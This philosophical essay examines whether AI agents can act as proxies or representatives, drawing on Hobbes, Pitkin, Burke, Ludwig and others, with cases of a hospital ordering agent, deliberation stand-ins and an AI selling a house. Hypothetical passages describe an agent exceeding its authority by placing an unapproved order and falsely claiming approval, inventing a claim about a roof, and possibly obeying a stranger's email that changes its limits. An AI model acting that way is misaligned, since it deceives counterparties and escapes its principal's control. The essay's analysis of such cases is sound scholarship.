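In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) extends the comparison between states and machines to AI, treating states and corporations as artificial agents that people built long before computers. Blake Smith, reviewing the book for the *Literary Review*, writes that Runciman sees these agents as both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it. According to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman*, he said in a lecture that a Leviathan, whether a state or a company such as Google, has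 no soul or conscience. He wants to adapt the checks that societies place on governments and corporations for use on AI.

If a bridge can be a person by fiction, then a legislature could make an AI system a person in the same way, whether or not the system has a mind.

But Hobbes's state can act only through human representatives, such as a minister who signs a treaty for it, whereas an AI agent represents the human being who instructs it. This difference matters for Runciman's checks, many of which work on the people inside an institution. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can send a director to prison. An AI agent has no people inside it, so the same checks would have to apply to the people who build, deploy and use it.

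### An AI agent orders gloves for a hospital

Suppose a hospital's trustees put a manager in charge of supplies, and she tells an AI agent to order surgical gloves for no more than $5,000. The agent finds a supplier and places an order for $4,600.

The agent is not the author of this order. It has no money of its own, and its only right to spend the hospital's money is the one it was given. It also cannot have an obligation in Hobbes's sense. According to the summary of Pitkin's book, Hobbes thinks people can have obligations only if they can know what those obligations are and have sufficient motive to fulfil them. Someone who cannot answer for his own acts cannot take responsibility for another's. If the agent passes part of the job to a second program, the authority for that part still has to come from the hospital's side.

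People could represent an AI agent if the law allowed it. Hobbes wrote in *De Homine* that even an inanimate thing can own goods and go to court, so an overseer might hold a fund in the agent's name as he would for a bridge. But then a person would be representing the agent, when the aim is for the agent to represent the hospital.

It is harder to decide whether the agent can be an actor. The definition in *Leviathan* depends on how people consider someone's words, so it might seem enough that the supplier takes the agent's order as the hospital's. Other passages are more restrictive. *De Homine* speaks of the words and actions "of men", and in a reply to Bishop Bramhall, Hobbes describes the Roman lawyer Cicero, who could speak for himself, his opponent and the judge in turn, as one "substance intelligent". Simendić, in his doctoral thesis, lists intelligent substance among the defining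 elements of a Hobbesian person. Hobbes would therefore probably have refused to call a machine an actor, but that does not settle whether his rules would work with one.

Under those rules, an ordinary actor needs very little will. The servant who hands over his master's money is carrying out his master's will, so Hobbes can call him an instrument. A sovereign does need a will of his own, because it has to replace his subjects' many conflicting wills. The glove-buying agent is much more like the servant than the sovereign. But in an early work that Brito Vieira quotes, Hobbes says that to be unjust someone must have "a natural and very will".

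The machine can therefore do the actor's job as long as its authority is real. The $4,600 order binds the hospital and would not have bound a human buyer personally, so it does not matter that the machine cannot take on obligations.

The result is different when the authority is only pretended. Suppose the manager asked the agent only to compare prices, but it placed the order anyway and told the supplier that she had approved it. The hospital is not the author and owes nothing unless it later adopts the order. By Hobbes's rule, the agreement binds only the actor, which here is the agent. But the agent has no money to pay with. Hobbes writes in chapter 17 that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", and a program does not fear a court or any other punishment. The operator could shut the agent down, but the supplier would still not be paid the $4,600.

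If a swindler had set up the agent to make false claims, Hobbes's rule would apply, because the swindler would be the one pretending and the program would be his mask. The rule leaves a gap only when no human pretended anything.

We could close it by making the hospital pay, but we would have to give up Hobbes's principle that an agreement obliges only its author. Or we could leave the loss with the supplier, who dealt with the agent at his own risk. This is fairer if he had a way to check the agent's authority. The digital credentials that South and colleagues propose could serve the same purpose as the wool buyer's letter of commission, and a supplier who did not ask for them would have less reason to complain.

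The end of chapter 16 offers another solution. Hobbes describes a "conditional" author, or surety, who undertakes to do something if another person has not done it by a certain time. The company that deploys the agent could promise suppliers to pay for any order that the named customer refuses to honour. This would go further than standing surety, because in the glove case the hospital has no debt for the company to guarantee. But the company would owe the $4,600 under its own promise, so Hobbes's principle would still hold. The company would also have a good reason to stop its agents from inventing approvals.

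## Language models stand in for citizens in a group decision

Hobbes's rules work for ordering surgical gloves, where the agent mainly needs authority to spend the money. Taking someone's place in a political discussion seems to require more, because the representative also has to convey what that person thinks. Researchers have begun to test whether a language model can do this for a particular person.

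### A model writes the critique

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each, three to five people considered a political question, such as whether to put a fixed tax on wealth above £10 million. They wrote their opinions, and a language model acting as mediator turned these into a draft statement for the group. Each person then critiqued the draft without seeing what the others had written, and the mediator used the critiques to revise it.

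The language models stood in for participants only in critiquing drafts. Jarrett and colleagues trained two models, one 30 times larger than the other, on critiques by 1,828 of the participants and tested them on the other 462. For each critique, the model received the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft, and some of the person's writing on other questions. Demographic facts such as age, income and party were a poor substitute for the person's own writing.

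We could ask a stand-in to write exactly what the person would have written. Jarrett and colleagues think this asks too much, since a change of wording may not matter, but also too little, since small errors can grow as a discussion goes on. They compare outcomes instead. In simplified form, their measure is the gap

|E[Q(final statement with the person)] − E[Q(final statement with the stand-in)]|

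Here Q is how strongly the participant agrees with the group's final statement, and E is the average over the ways the discussion might go. A smaller gap means a better representative. The full definition takes the largest gap across all mediators and measures of agreement in a given class.

The researchers used another model to estimate whether the participants would agree with the new statements, instead of asking them. Critiques from untrained models lowered the estimated agreement significantly, while those from trained models lowered it little or not at all. A large language model also compared the new statements with the original ones. When stand-ins wrote every critique in a group, the small untrained model fell 30% short of the score for real critiques. When a stand-in replaced only one person, the shortfall was 13% and varied little between models.

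Jarrett and colleagues suspect this happens because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If so, a stand-in for someone with an outlying critique could write nonsense and still get the same outcome, because the mediator would have ignored that person anyway. The full definition guards against this by considering other mediators, but the experiment had only one. Equal outcomes are therefore good evidence of representation only where the person's words could have changed the outcome.

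One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small trained model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The large model's critique also agreed, but added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave.

### Predicting what people would say

An earlier project tested prediction without any group decision. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which builds on this work, the simulations originally matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

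Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the revised results, people repeat 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks. A simulation based on both the interview and other survey answers gets 72.8% right, which is about 92% of the rate at which people repeat themselves. A simulation given only a person's demographics gets 60.4% right, barely better than the 59.3% achieved by giving everyone the most common answer.

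The extra information did not help the simulations in games where participants could win or lose real money, and none of the simulations predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. A vote on a local tax may be more like these games than like a survey, so a simulation that predicts opinions well may not predict the vote well.

For *Habermolt* (2026), Low, Duys and colleagues opened a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It checks the open discussions at intervals she sets, joins those where its notes seem sufficient, and writes an opinion for her. The agents also propose joint statements and rank them, and the site calculates which one wins. The user can edit or withdraw what her agent wrote, and the site then recalculates the result. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to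 140 discussions.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models filled gaps in their notes with their own default responses.

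### Pitkin's four views

Hanna Pitkin complained that Hobbes left out what a representative owes to the people he represents. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), she says that to represent something is to make it present again. She distinguishes four views of how this happens, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in its entry *Political Representation*.

Formalistic views concern the arrangements that begin and end representation. On the authorization view, representation depends on how the representative got her position, for example by election. On the accountability view, it depends on whether the people she represents can punish her or make her answer to them. Neither view includes a standard for doing the job well, so a member of parliament who takes no part in debates is still a representative.

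The next two views concern what Pitkin calls "standing for" others. A descriptive representative resembles the people she stands for, as when a citizens' assembly has the same mix of ages and incomes as the country. A symbolic representative stands for people as a monarch does, and succeeds if they accept her as standing for them.

On the substantive view, representing people means "acting for" them. The representative must act in their interest while treating them as people who can act and judge for themselves. She need not always do what they want, but their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and if she is often in conflict with them, something has gone wrong. Pitkin never fully explains how the four views fit together, and they can lead to different judgments of the same representative.

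### Likeness, authority and responsiveness

A model that predicts someone's answers is a descriptive representative of her because its answers resemble hers. That doesn't mean it has her authority or responds to her wishes.

Suppose a town meeting will vote on ten proposals. A university has trained a model on old survey answers from Rosa, a resident, and the model would vote as she would on nine of the ten. Rosa has asked her brother to vote for her, but he misremembers some of her views and would vote as she would on only seven. If the meeting accepts votes by proxy, all ten of his votes count as hers, including the three mistakes. The model's votes would not count as hers even if it got all ten right, because she never authorized it to vote for her.

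The night before the meeting, Rosa reads a report on flooding and changes her mind about three proposals on which her brother and the model had both matched her. She texts her brother, who changes his three votes and still matches her on seven proposals. Nobody gives the model this information, so it drops from nine matches to six. Its earlier score measured how closely its answers matched hers, but not whether they would change if hers did.

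The participants in Jarrett and colleagues' study were in a position similar to Rosa's. They had consented to take part in research, which is not the same as authorizing a model to speak for them, and the discussions bound no one. Users of Habermolt do authorize their agents, in Hobbes's sense, when they set the agents up and choose how often they run. This authority is broad because the agent picks the discussions, and a user may not know about most of them.

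Descriptive likeness can also fail for a group even when it holds for each member. Suppose ten residents answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each disagrees with the other nine on a different question. Stand-ins that always give the majority's answer would be right about every resident 90% of the time. But they would vote unanimously on all ten questions, hiding the one dissent on each. Park and colleagues found a milder version of this. The answers of their best-informed simulations from Claude Opus 5.5 had a spread only 87% as wide as that of people's real answers, and the figure was 70% for simulations given only demographics.

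There is less to report on symbolic representation, because it depends on whether people accept a stand-in as theirs. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test of a representative. Low and colleagues compared ways of producing a joint statement by how well each statement represented the participants, but they used language models as the judges.

### Burke at Bristol

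The substantive view leads to an old dispute about whether a representative should follow instructions or her own judgement. Edmund Burke's fellow member for Bristol had said that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), Burke told the voters who had just elected him that their wishes should have great weight, but that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he gives it up to please them.

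Burke's main argument is that lawmaking is a matter of reason and therefore requires deliberation. He grants that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he thinks it makes no sense for the decision to come before the discussion, or for the people who decide to be 300 miles from those who hear the arguments. He adds that Parliament is the assembly of one nation and not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests, so a member should oppose his own city if what it wants would clearly harm the rest of the country.

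A representative who follows instructions is called a delegate, while one who follows his own judgement is called a trustee. The delegate view is usually associated with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Another argument for it is that voters have to live with the results. Pitkin thinks each view is partly right about what representation means, because the representative must really act, but the people she represents must in some sense act through her.

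The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that the dispute mixes up three questions: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement she relies on, and how much she responds to the threat of losing her position. Burke treated the first two as one question when he defended both the national interest and his own judgement. A digital stand-in can rely entirely on its user's judgement, like a perfect delegate, without responding to any threat of losing its position.

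Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the voter in the short and the long term. In one version, a weight α determined how much the short term counted:

value of a vote = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

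Suppose the model gives a vote for a higher minimum wage 40 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a vote against it 60 and 50. If α is 0.8, the vote against wins by 58 to 46. If α is 0.2, the vote in favour wins by 64 to 52. Whoever chooses α can therefore change the voter's vote even when her views stay the same.

When the long term counted most, the trustees moved towards expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and climate change. Among Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But on contested issues, the trustees moved towards the answer the model gave when it represented nobody. For Republican profiles, delegates gave that answer 19% of the time and trustees nearly 62%, whereas for Democratic profiles the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The voters were invented and the models are no longer current, so we should not expect the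 same figures for real Republicans today.

Still, the result shows a weakness in using Burke to defend AI trustees. Burke was one of more than 500 members of Parliament, who judged differently from one another. If thousands of voters used trustees built on the same model, the same judgement would determine thousands of votes.

Delegates avoid this problem only where they have instructions to follow. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on digital stand-ins for citizens, tests whether models can recover people's views on proposals that they have never rated. On such a proposal, a person may have no view to recover until she thinks about it. (Someone who has to guess an unconscious patient's wishes faces a similar difficulty.)

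Burke's argument about deliberation also applies to delegates. On Habermolt, the agents can read the other participants' opinions while their users are elsewhere. If an argument would have changed a user's mind, her agent's notes will not show it. When a user edits an opinion, the site cannot distinguish a correction of her agent's mistake from a change of mind.

### Holding a stand-in to account

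Bristol's voters could remove Burke, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when he saw that he would lose. A language model has no seat to lose, and an angry crowd can't embarrass it, so it is unclear what holding it to account would involve.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. A representative may be accountable because people can punish her, or because she has to explain what she did and why. Mansbridge also thinks punishment matters less if people choose a representative who already wants what they want, since she needs less watching.

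Switching off a stand-in is more like choosing a different representative than punishing one. It would not punish the stand-in, just as shutting down the glove-buying agent would not punish that agent. A Habermolt user is better off than Bristol's voters, who had to wait six years to choose someone else. A developer can also retrain a model so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake, which serves part of the purpose of deterrence.

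But switching the stand-in off does not withdraw the opinions it has already submitted. On Habermolt, correcting an agent's notes affects only its later opinions, so the user has to notice and fix any earlier mistakes herself. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. It seems more likely that many of the others never looked than that they were all satisfied. The site sends each user a weekly email about the contribution most likely to misrepresent her, but it chooses that contribution by comparing contributions with the agent's notes, so it may miss a mistake if the notes are wrong.

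A model standing in for a citizen can give reasons for any vote, but those reasons may have little to do with how it chose that vote. Mansbridge describes a better kind of explanation, in which representative and constituent question each other to find out whether they still agree. A user and her agent could do some of this in regular interviews, although only the user would have anything at stake.

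Other forms of accountability apply to organizations. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who study international bodies, say that courts, funders and customers, among others, can constrain unelected representatives. All three could also put pressure on the company that runs a stand-in. Switching off the stand-in is therefore enough to end its authority, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable for what the stand-in has already said in someone's name.

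### Acceptance and claims

An AI agent qualifies more easily under Rehfeld's general theory of representation, in which someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. This explains how a dictator's envoy can represent a country at the United Nations although its people never chose him. By the same reasoning, if a town council lets residents' AI agents speak at its meetings and treats what they say as the residents' views, the agents are representatives, even if they have no minds and the residents never agreed.

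The philosopher Wendy Salkin also thinks that an audience can make someone an informal representative, for instance by inviting him to speak for a group, even if he does not know about it or want it. But she denies that this is authorization, which requires someone to grant a power consciously. Suppose the council asks a chatbot what the tenants of a housing estate want, and cuts a bus route because of its answer. On Rehfeld's theory, the tenants have a representative that none of them has ever heard of. Rehfeld can fairly reply that he is describing who is a representative, not who ought to be one. But then his theory leaves open whether the chatbot's words count as the tenants' own, as a proxy's words would.

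Michael Saward, another political theorist, treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. A maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent, and presents this claim to an audience. Suppose a software company tells the council that its chatbot speaks for the struggling tenant. The company is the maker, the chatbot is the subject, "the struggling tenant" is the object, the real tenants are the referent, and the council is the audience. The chatbot does not have to understand the claim or even make it. In *Liminal representation*, Saward adds that even self-appointed representatives depend on recognition by others.

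Saward denies that people have ready-made interests that a representative merely brings into politics. There is some truth in this, since tenants may discover what they want only when somebody starts speaking for them. But if a representative's claim to speak for tenants helps to create their interests, it is hard to say that the company has misrepresented them. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019), amends Saward's theory by separating acting for someone from portraying someone as something. The company portrays the tenants as struggling, but that does not mean its chatbot acts for them. Fossen can therefore keep Pitkin's requirement that representatives respond to the people they act for.

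People also need a chance to contest a claim before we can treat their silence as acceptance. The tenants can object to the chatbot only if they find out about it, and a Habermolt agent can submit an opinion to a discussion that its user has never opened.

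## An estate agent sells a house: what makes the sale the owner's act

House sales leave less doubt than council meetings about who has agreed to what. Suppose Irene is moving to Portugal and wants to sell her house in Leeds. Most estate agents only find a buyer and leave the signing to the owner. But Irene will be travelling, so she gives her agent, Paul, a power of attorney to sell the house for at least £300,000. A dentist offers £310,000, and Paul signs the contract while Irene is asleep on a train.

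Irene has sold her house, although she did nothing that day and has never heard of the dentist. Ludwig's explanation starts with the rules of games.

### How a signature comes to count

Some rules regulate an activity that people could carry on without them. Drivers in Austria must keep to the right, but someone who drives on the left there is still driving. Other rules are constitutive, meaning that following them is part of what the activity is. Two people who push chess pieces around without regard to the rules are not playing chess. Ludwig takes this distinction from the American philosopher John Searle.

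Constitutive rules govern an activity that does not exist until people follow them. Ludwig explains how this is possible by dividing the activity into a pattern of behaviour that could come about by accident and a requirement that people produce this pattern intentionally and, if it takes several of them, together. Two toddlers who happened to move chess pieces exactly as two grandmasters once did would not have played chess. Similarly, if two actors signed a perfect copy of Irene's contract on stage, no house would be sold.

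The rules of chess specify how a pawn moves, but not which object is the pawn. If a pawn is missing, the players can use a bottle top, as long as both treat it as a pawn. The bottle top then has a status function, a function that something can serve only because the people involved accept it in that function. For Ludwig, this acceptance consists mainly in what people intend to do with the object together, and less in what they believe about it. A banknote in a drawer keeps its status function because people are disposed to use it as money when someone takes it out.

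Signatures also have status functions, which ink cannot perform by itself. In *What are Group Speech Acts?* (2020), Ludwig describes the function of a seller's signature as signalling formal consent to the transfer of the property.

A status role is a status function that someone fills by acting intentionally. A woman who stands in for the white king on a giant chessboard has a status function but no status role, because she only has to stand where the players put her. People can have some roles, such as defendant or prisoner of war, without accepting them. Other roles, such as goalkeeper or judge, require the holder's acceptance, and Ludwig puts proxies in this group.

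Irene gives Paul his role by authorizing him, and he accepts it. Buyers, banks and courts already accept powers of attorney, so his signature has the same status function as hers would have. Irene therefore counts as selling the house on the day Paul signs, even though she spends that day on a train.

### Irene's part in the sale

Suppose a neighbour recommended Paul to Irene, and she would never have found a buyer without that recommendation. The neighbour helped to cause the sale, but he did not sell anything. Ludwig calls Irene a constitutive agent of the sale, meaning that what she did is part of the sale itself, not just a cause of it.

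One of his examples of constitution is painting a wall blue. The painter thereby colours the wall, and the colouring is not a further effect of the painting. Another is a group surrounding a house, where each person is part of what surrounds it. Unlike the people in that group, Irene had finished her part weeks before Paul did his. She is more like the first runner in a relay race, who has stopped running by the time her team wins.

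We cannot describe everything a proxy does as something the principal does. You can't butter your bread by getting someone else to butter it, for example. Ludwig says of his own version of the house sale, "He signs the documents, but I sell the house." Ludwig also thinks that citizens are agents of the arrests that police officers make for them, although we say only that the officer arrested someone. So Irene may have had a part in the signing even though we would not say "Irene signed".

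Even if a sale has the right legal effects, it is not the owner's own act unless she authorized it. A court-appointed guardian can sell a child's house, and the buyer will own it just as securely as the dentist owns Irene's. But Ludwig denies that the guardian is the child's proxy, because the child did not authorize anyone. We say that the guardian acted for the child, not that the child sold a house.

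### What Irene did intentionally

Irene is in the same position as the man in Ludwig's example whose attorney picked his shares. She intentionally sold her house through Paul. She also sold it to a dentist, for £310,000, on a Thursday, but not intentionally, since only Paul intended those details.

Garcia-Godinez adds that sometimes only a general description of the proxy's act applies to the principal. If a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy but leaves the wording to her, and she uses derogatory language, the company has announced the policy but may not have said those words. Similarly, Ludwig says that when we report what a group said through its spokesperson, we usually give the gist of what it meant to convey.

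The dentist owns the house only if Irene sold it to her in particular, not merely to somebody. Selling to the dentist must therefore be something Irene did, even though she did not do it intentionally.

### Signing the power of attorney and signing the contract

Copp gives an earlier account in *Collective actions and secondary actions* (1979). Garcia-Godinez explains a secondary action as one that we attribute to an agent because of what someone else did. On Copp's view, the other person's action constitutes the principal's, so Irene's selling the house would consist in Paul's signing the contract.

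Garcia-Godinez thinks this leaves out the authorization. He holds that a proxy action is made up of two events, the authorization and the execution, and that somebody performs each intentionally. Paul's signing is only the execution, and the sale consists of that signing together with Irene's act of authorizing him.

One difficulty with this view is that it seems to make the sale begin too early. If Irene signed the power of attorney on 2 March and Paul signed the contract on 23 March, the sale seems to have begun three weeks before anyone was committed to it. Copp could say instead that the authorization is a condition for the signing to count as a sale, but not part of the sale itself. Similarly, a referee has to start a football match before anyone can score, but starting the match is not part of the goal.

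Garcia-Godinez still better explains why the sale is Irene's act, since on Copp's account only Paul does anything. The problem about dates is also less serious than it looks. A murderer who posts a poisoned cake on Monday has not killed his victim until she eats it on Friday, but posting it is part of how he kills her.

Irene must have the power to sell the house, and Paul must agree to act for her. Garcia-Godinez is stricter than Ludwig here, since he holds that no one can have a status role without accepting it.

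He also requires both the principal and the proxy to be agents who can make their own decisions. This is why he says a principal acts "through" a proxy and not "by means of" one. Someone might show a visitor where he lives by means of a map, but a map is only an instrument. A dog cannot be its owner's proxy either, because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything.

Irene and Paul both intend the sale, but they can have different reasons. She wants the money for a flat in Portugal. According to Garcia-Godinez, Paul's reason is that she has authorized him and he has taken on an obligation by accepting. Paul also wants his commission, which explains why he took the job, but he signs a contract for Irene's house rather than the one next door because she authorized him to.

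### When the proxy's choice makes no sense to the principal

Grace Paterson, a philosopher of language, adds a condition about how the proxy uses his authority. Altner and Rachar (2024) summarize her view in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency. For a principal to be responsible for a proxy's action in just the same way as if she had performed it herself, the proxy must be authorized and must act in a way that is coherent from the principal's perspective.

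Suppose the dentist will pay the £310,000 only if Irene leaves her piano behind. The power of attorney covers the contents of the house, so Paul agrees. But Irene is a pianist, and she has already paid to ship the piano to Lisbon. The sale should still bind her, because the dentist couldn't check it against her plans. So a contract can hold without coherence with her plans. But Irene could fairly say that giving up the piano wasn't her act in the way that selling the house was, and Paterson's condition would explain why.

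A proxy, like a tool, extends what the principal can do, but a proxy also makes choices. Someone who uses a long-handled grabber to pick up a can has picked up the can, and the grabber makes no choices that could separate her from the act. If a proxy's choices make no sense to the principal, she may be alienated from the result, even though she has to live with it. The proxy has still represented her, but it is less clear that she has acted through him.

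### What Paul has to intend

Ludwig's description of the spokesperson suggests what a proxy intends. The spokesperson speaks intentionally, in her role, to convey what the group is committing itself to. By analogy, Paul intends to sign this contract as Irene's attorney, so that his signature commits her to transferring the house.

Accepting the role also requires little. Ludwig notes that people can still have a role if they accepted it insincerely or later changed their minds. If Paul took the job without meaning to do any work, he would still be Irene's attorney, and she could complain that he was a bad one.

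Ludwig thinks that whatever proxies do as proxies is intentional by its nature, so on his view Paul does need the intention. We can test this by supposing that Paul signs absent-mindedly.

Paul might be thinking only about lunch as he signs, and the sale would be unaffected. He would still be signing intentionally, just as an experienced driver changes gear intentionally without thinking about it. If someone interrupted him, he could say that he was signing Irene's contract.

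Or the contract might have slipped into a pile of delivery notes, so that he signs it believing it is a receipt for office chairs. Although he signs the paper intentionally, he does not intentionally sell a house. Garcia-Godinez requires the execution to be intentional, so on his account there is no proxy action and Irene has not sold anything. This is hard on the dentist, who has received a signed contract that looks normal. Contract law generally goes by what a signature reasonably appears to mean, so a court might well hold Irene to the sale, as it might if she had made the same mistake herself.

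Ludwig's account suggests an explanation. He says that people stretch the word "announcement" to cover insincere announcements because an audience cannot see the difference. We can likewise stretch the word "sale" to cover a signature that looks exactly like a deliberate one. The practice of signing contracts depends on people usually meaning what they sign, but once the practice exists, it can work despite an occasional signature that nobody meant.

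This has limits. If Paul's cat walks across his tablet and completes an electronic signature, the dentist may be fooled for a while, but there is little reason to say that Irene has sold her house once everyone knows what happened.

Accepting an offer also raises the question of whose intention counts. In *Group speakers*, Paterson (2019) discusses a negotiator who accepts a deal for a union before its members have heard the terms. Accepting a deal requires a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect the other side partly by getting them to recognize that very intention. The negotiator has this intention and the members don't, yet the union accepts the deal. Paterson concludes that the speaker is whoever has certain responsibilities for what is said, who may not be the one with the intention.

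Paterson argues that an intention among the members to accept if the employer met their demands would not carry itself out. I can intend to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, see that it is, and still leave the umbrella at home. The employer also has to recognize an acceptance, and a conditional plan to accept is not one. Paterson does not object to the view that the negotiator's intention counts as the union's because she is authorized, but points out that a negotiator sometimes speaks for herself. We have to know when she is speaking for the union before we can tell which of her intentions belong to it.

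By this reasoning, when Paul tells the dentist that the offer is accepted, Irene accepts it, though the communicative intention is Paul's. Paterson does not claim that a speech act could occur without any communicative intention.

### Whether recognition is enough

In *Avatars as Proxies* (2023), Sweeney puts much more weight on how other people treat the proxy. She adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, on which a proxy both stands for something and can stand in for it. The word "cup" stands for a cup, but you can't drink from it. Oat milk can stand in for cow's milk but doesn't stand for it, so neither is a full proxy.

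According to Sweeney, a proxy relationship begins with mutual consent and lasts as long as the community recognizes it. In her example, Bill can no longer attend council meetings and sends John in his place. John represents him faithfully, but over time the other members come to think of John as speaking for himself, and the relationship begins to fail. John still intends to represent Bill, so that intention alone cannot make him Bill's proxy.

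It does not follow that recognition alone could do so. Everyone recognizes the court-appointed guardian, but if Ludwig is right, she is not the child's proxy. The people present can also be wrong about who is a proxy. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected to Ludwig's theory on the grounds that a sexist audience might ignore a police department's spokeswoman, who would still be its spokeswoman. Ludwig replied that the wider legal community sustains her role, whether or not a particular audience cooperates. Similarly, a buyer who refuses to deal with Paul does not end his power of attorney. Bill could likewise say that the council's rules still make John his proxy, however the members have come to see John.

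So a house sale through a proxy needs a community that accepts such arrangements and an owner who authorizes the proxy. It may also need the proxy to have an intention, and that question matters more when the proxy is a machine.

### An AI agent signs the contract

Suppose Irene uses an AI agent instead of Paul. She gives it access to her email and her electronic signature account, and tells it to sell the house for at least £300,000. At three in the morning, it compares two offers of £310,000, chooses the dentist's because her mortgage is already approved, and signs the contract. We can interpret this in three ways, depending on what we think the AI agent has in place of Paul's intention.

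On the first reading, the program has the same kind of intention as Paul. It believes that Irene has authorized the sale and signs so that she will be committed to it. This would satisfy the part of Garcia-Godinez's theory that the cat fails, and Copp could accept it too, if such a system counted as a person. But Garcia-Godinez also requires the proxy to accept the role and thereby take on an obligation. A reply of "Happy to help" when Irene gave the program the job would be weak evidence that it accepted, because its training encourages such replies. Its ability to turn down some tasks is better evidence that it could accept one, but a system might refuse tasks without being able to bind itself to those it takes on. The same doubt applies to Ludwig's theory, since he also thinks proxies must accept their roles.

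On the second reading, the AI agent has a functional counterpart of an intention, an internal state that does the same job. The state would keep the agent working towards the sale when the first buyer drops out, and would make it stop when its authority ends. Irene could test this by withdrawing the authority just as the dentist asks for a signature, and by having a stranger email the agent to say that the minimum price is now £200,000. An agent that stopped in the first case and ignored the stranger in the second would be using her authorization to determine which contracts it may sign. If it obeyed the stranger, it would lack the counterpart of Paul's intention to act as her attorney, however skilfully it negotiated.

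Garcia-Godinez can't easily reject this reading just because software has no inner life. He thinks companies can act intentionally, and a company has no inner life apart from those of its members. He could reply that a company's decisions are at least made up of human decisions. Ludwig has more reason to reject this reading. He explains what groups do by the connected intentions of individual people and does not treat the group as an agent with its own mind. So he has no example of an intention that doesn't belong to an individual person, and he would need to be convinced that software can join in accepting a role.

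Paterson's condition of coherence is easier to apply, because we can ask whether the agent's choices make sense from Irene's perspective without first deciding what the agent is. Sweeney expects software to have serious trouble meeting this condition. Human proxies often don't know what the principal would want, but they can set aside their own preferences and work it out from what they know about her. Sweeney sees no reliable way for an avatar to fill such gaps, and fears that people will have to answer for decisions they would never have made. Irene's wishes for the piano are one such gap, and an agent could avoid the problem by messaging her before giving it away, rather than guessing.

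On the third reading, the AI agent has no intention or anything like one, but people give its signatures a status, as they do with a royal seal. A seal on a decree can commit the crown. Ludwig uses the royal seal as an example of something with a status function. The seal has no status role, because it cannot accept one or act in it. If the AI agent is like a seal, it is not Irene's proxy, and she has sold the house by using it.

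Ludwig can easily allow this. He already treats press releases and website postings as ways for a group to speak, with authorized people behind them who usually remain unseen. Here Irene is the person behind the signature. Copp and Garcia-Godinez could also agree that she has sold her house this way, but neither could say she acted through another, because nobody else has acted.

However, the AI agent is not exactly like a seal. A person chooses a decree before sealing it, whereas the AI agent itself chose the dentist. When Paul signed, he intended to sell to the dentist in particular, although Irene did not. With the AI agent, nobody had that intention. This may matter less than it seems to, because we readily say that an owner who puts her house into an automatic online auction sold it to the highest bidder, even though no one chose that bidder.

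Paterson's argument about negotiators is a bigger problem for the seal reading. If acceptance requires a communicative intention, someone must have had one, and Irene was asleep at three in the morning. Her instruction to the AI agent was only a plan to accept if the price was high enough. Part of Paterson's argument is somewhat weaker here, because a program that always carries out its instructions would not leave the umbrella at home. But the dentist still has to recognize an acceptance and not just a plan. The best answer is that when Irene connected her signature account, she intended anyone who received a contract signed from it to take her as bound. That would be a communicative intention, although she formed it in advance and with no particular person in mind.

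Sweeney could go further and call the AI agent a full proxy even on this reading. Her clearest example of a full proxy is an imagined avatar that learns a person's preferences from a growing record of what he says and does, and then acts without his direct control. She does not require the avatar to have intentions. She can also explain how the AI agent differs from a king's seal. The seal stands for the king but cannot negotiate in his place, whereas the dentist can bargain with the AI agent as she would have with Irene.

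On all three readings, if the AI agent acts for anyone, it acts for Irene. Chirag Arora's work on machine speech gives a reason to question this assumption. He argues that some machine utterances are better understood as proxy assertions, made on behalf of the people who design or deploy the machine, than as the machine's own. Other philosophers hold that a talking machine makes its own assertions, because its words inform people in the same way as a person's would.

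Suppose that while negotiating, the AI agent tells the dentist that the roof was replaced in 2019, though Irene never mentioned the roof. On Arora's view, the company that runs the service may have made this assertion. But the company can't be the seller, because it doesn't own the house. One email could therefore contain the company's statement about the roof and Irene's acceptance of the offer, with nothing to show which words are whose. Irene also deployed the agent, in the sense that she set it to negotiate with buyers, and most buyers would assume that information about a house comes from its owner. If the roof leaks, the dentist will want to know whether Irene or the company told her it was new.

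## An airline's chatbot misstates a policy: who speaks for an organization

If Irene's roof leaks, the dentist can ask Irene herself whether she ever claimed it was new. An airline can answer a question only through someone or something else, such as an employee, a web page or a chatbot. When one of these misstates the airline's policy, it is hard to say whether the airline has told its customer something false or told the customer nothing.

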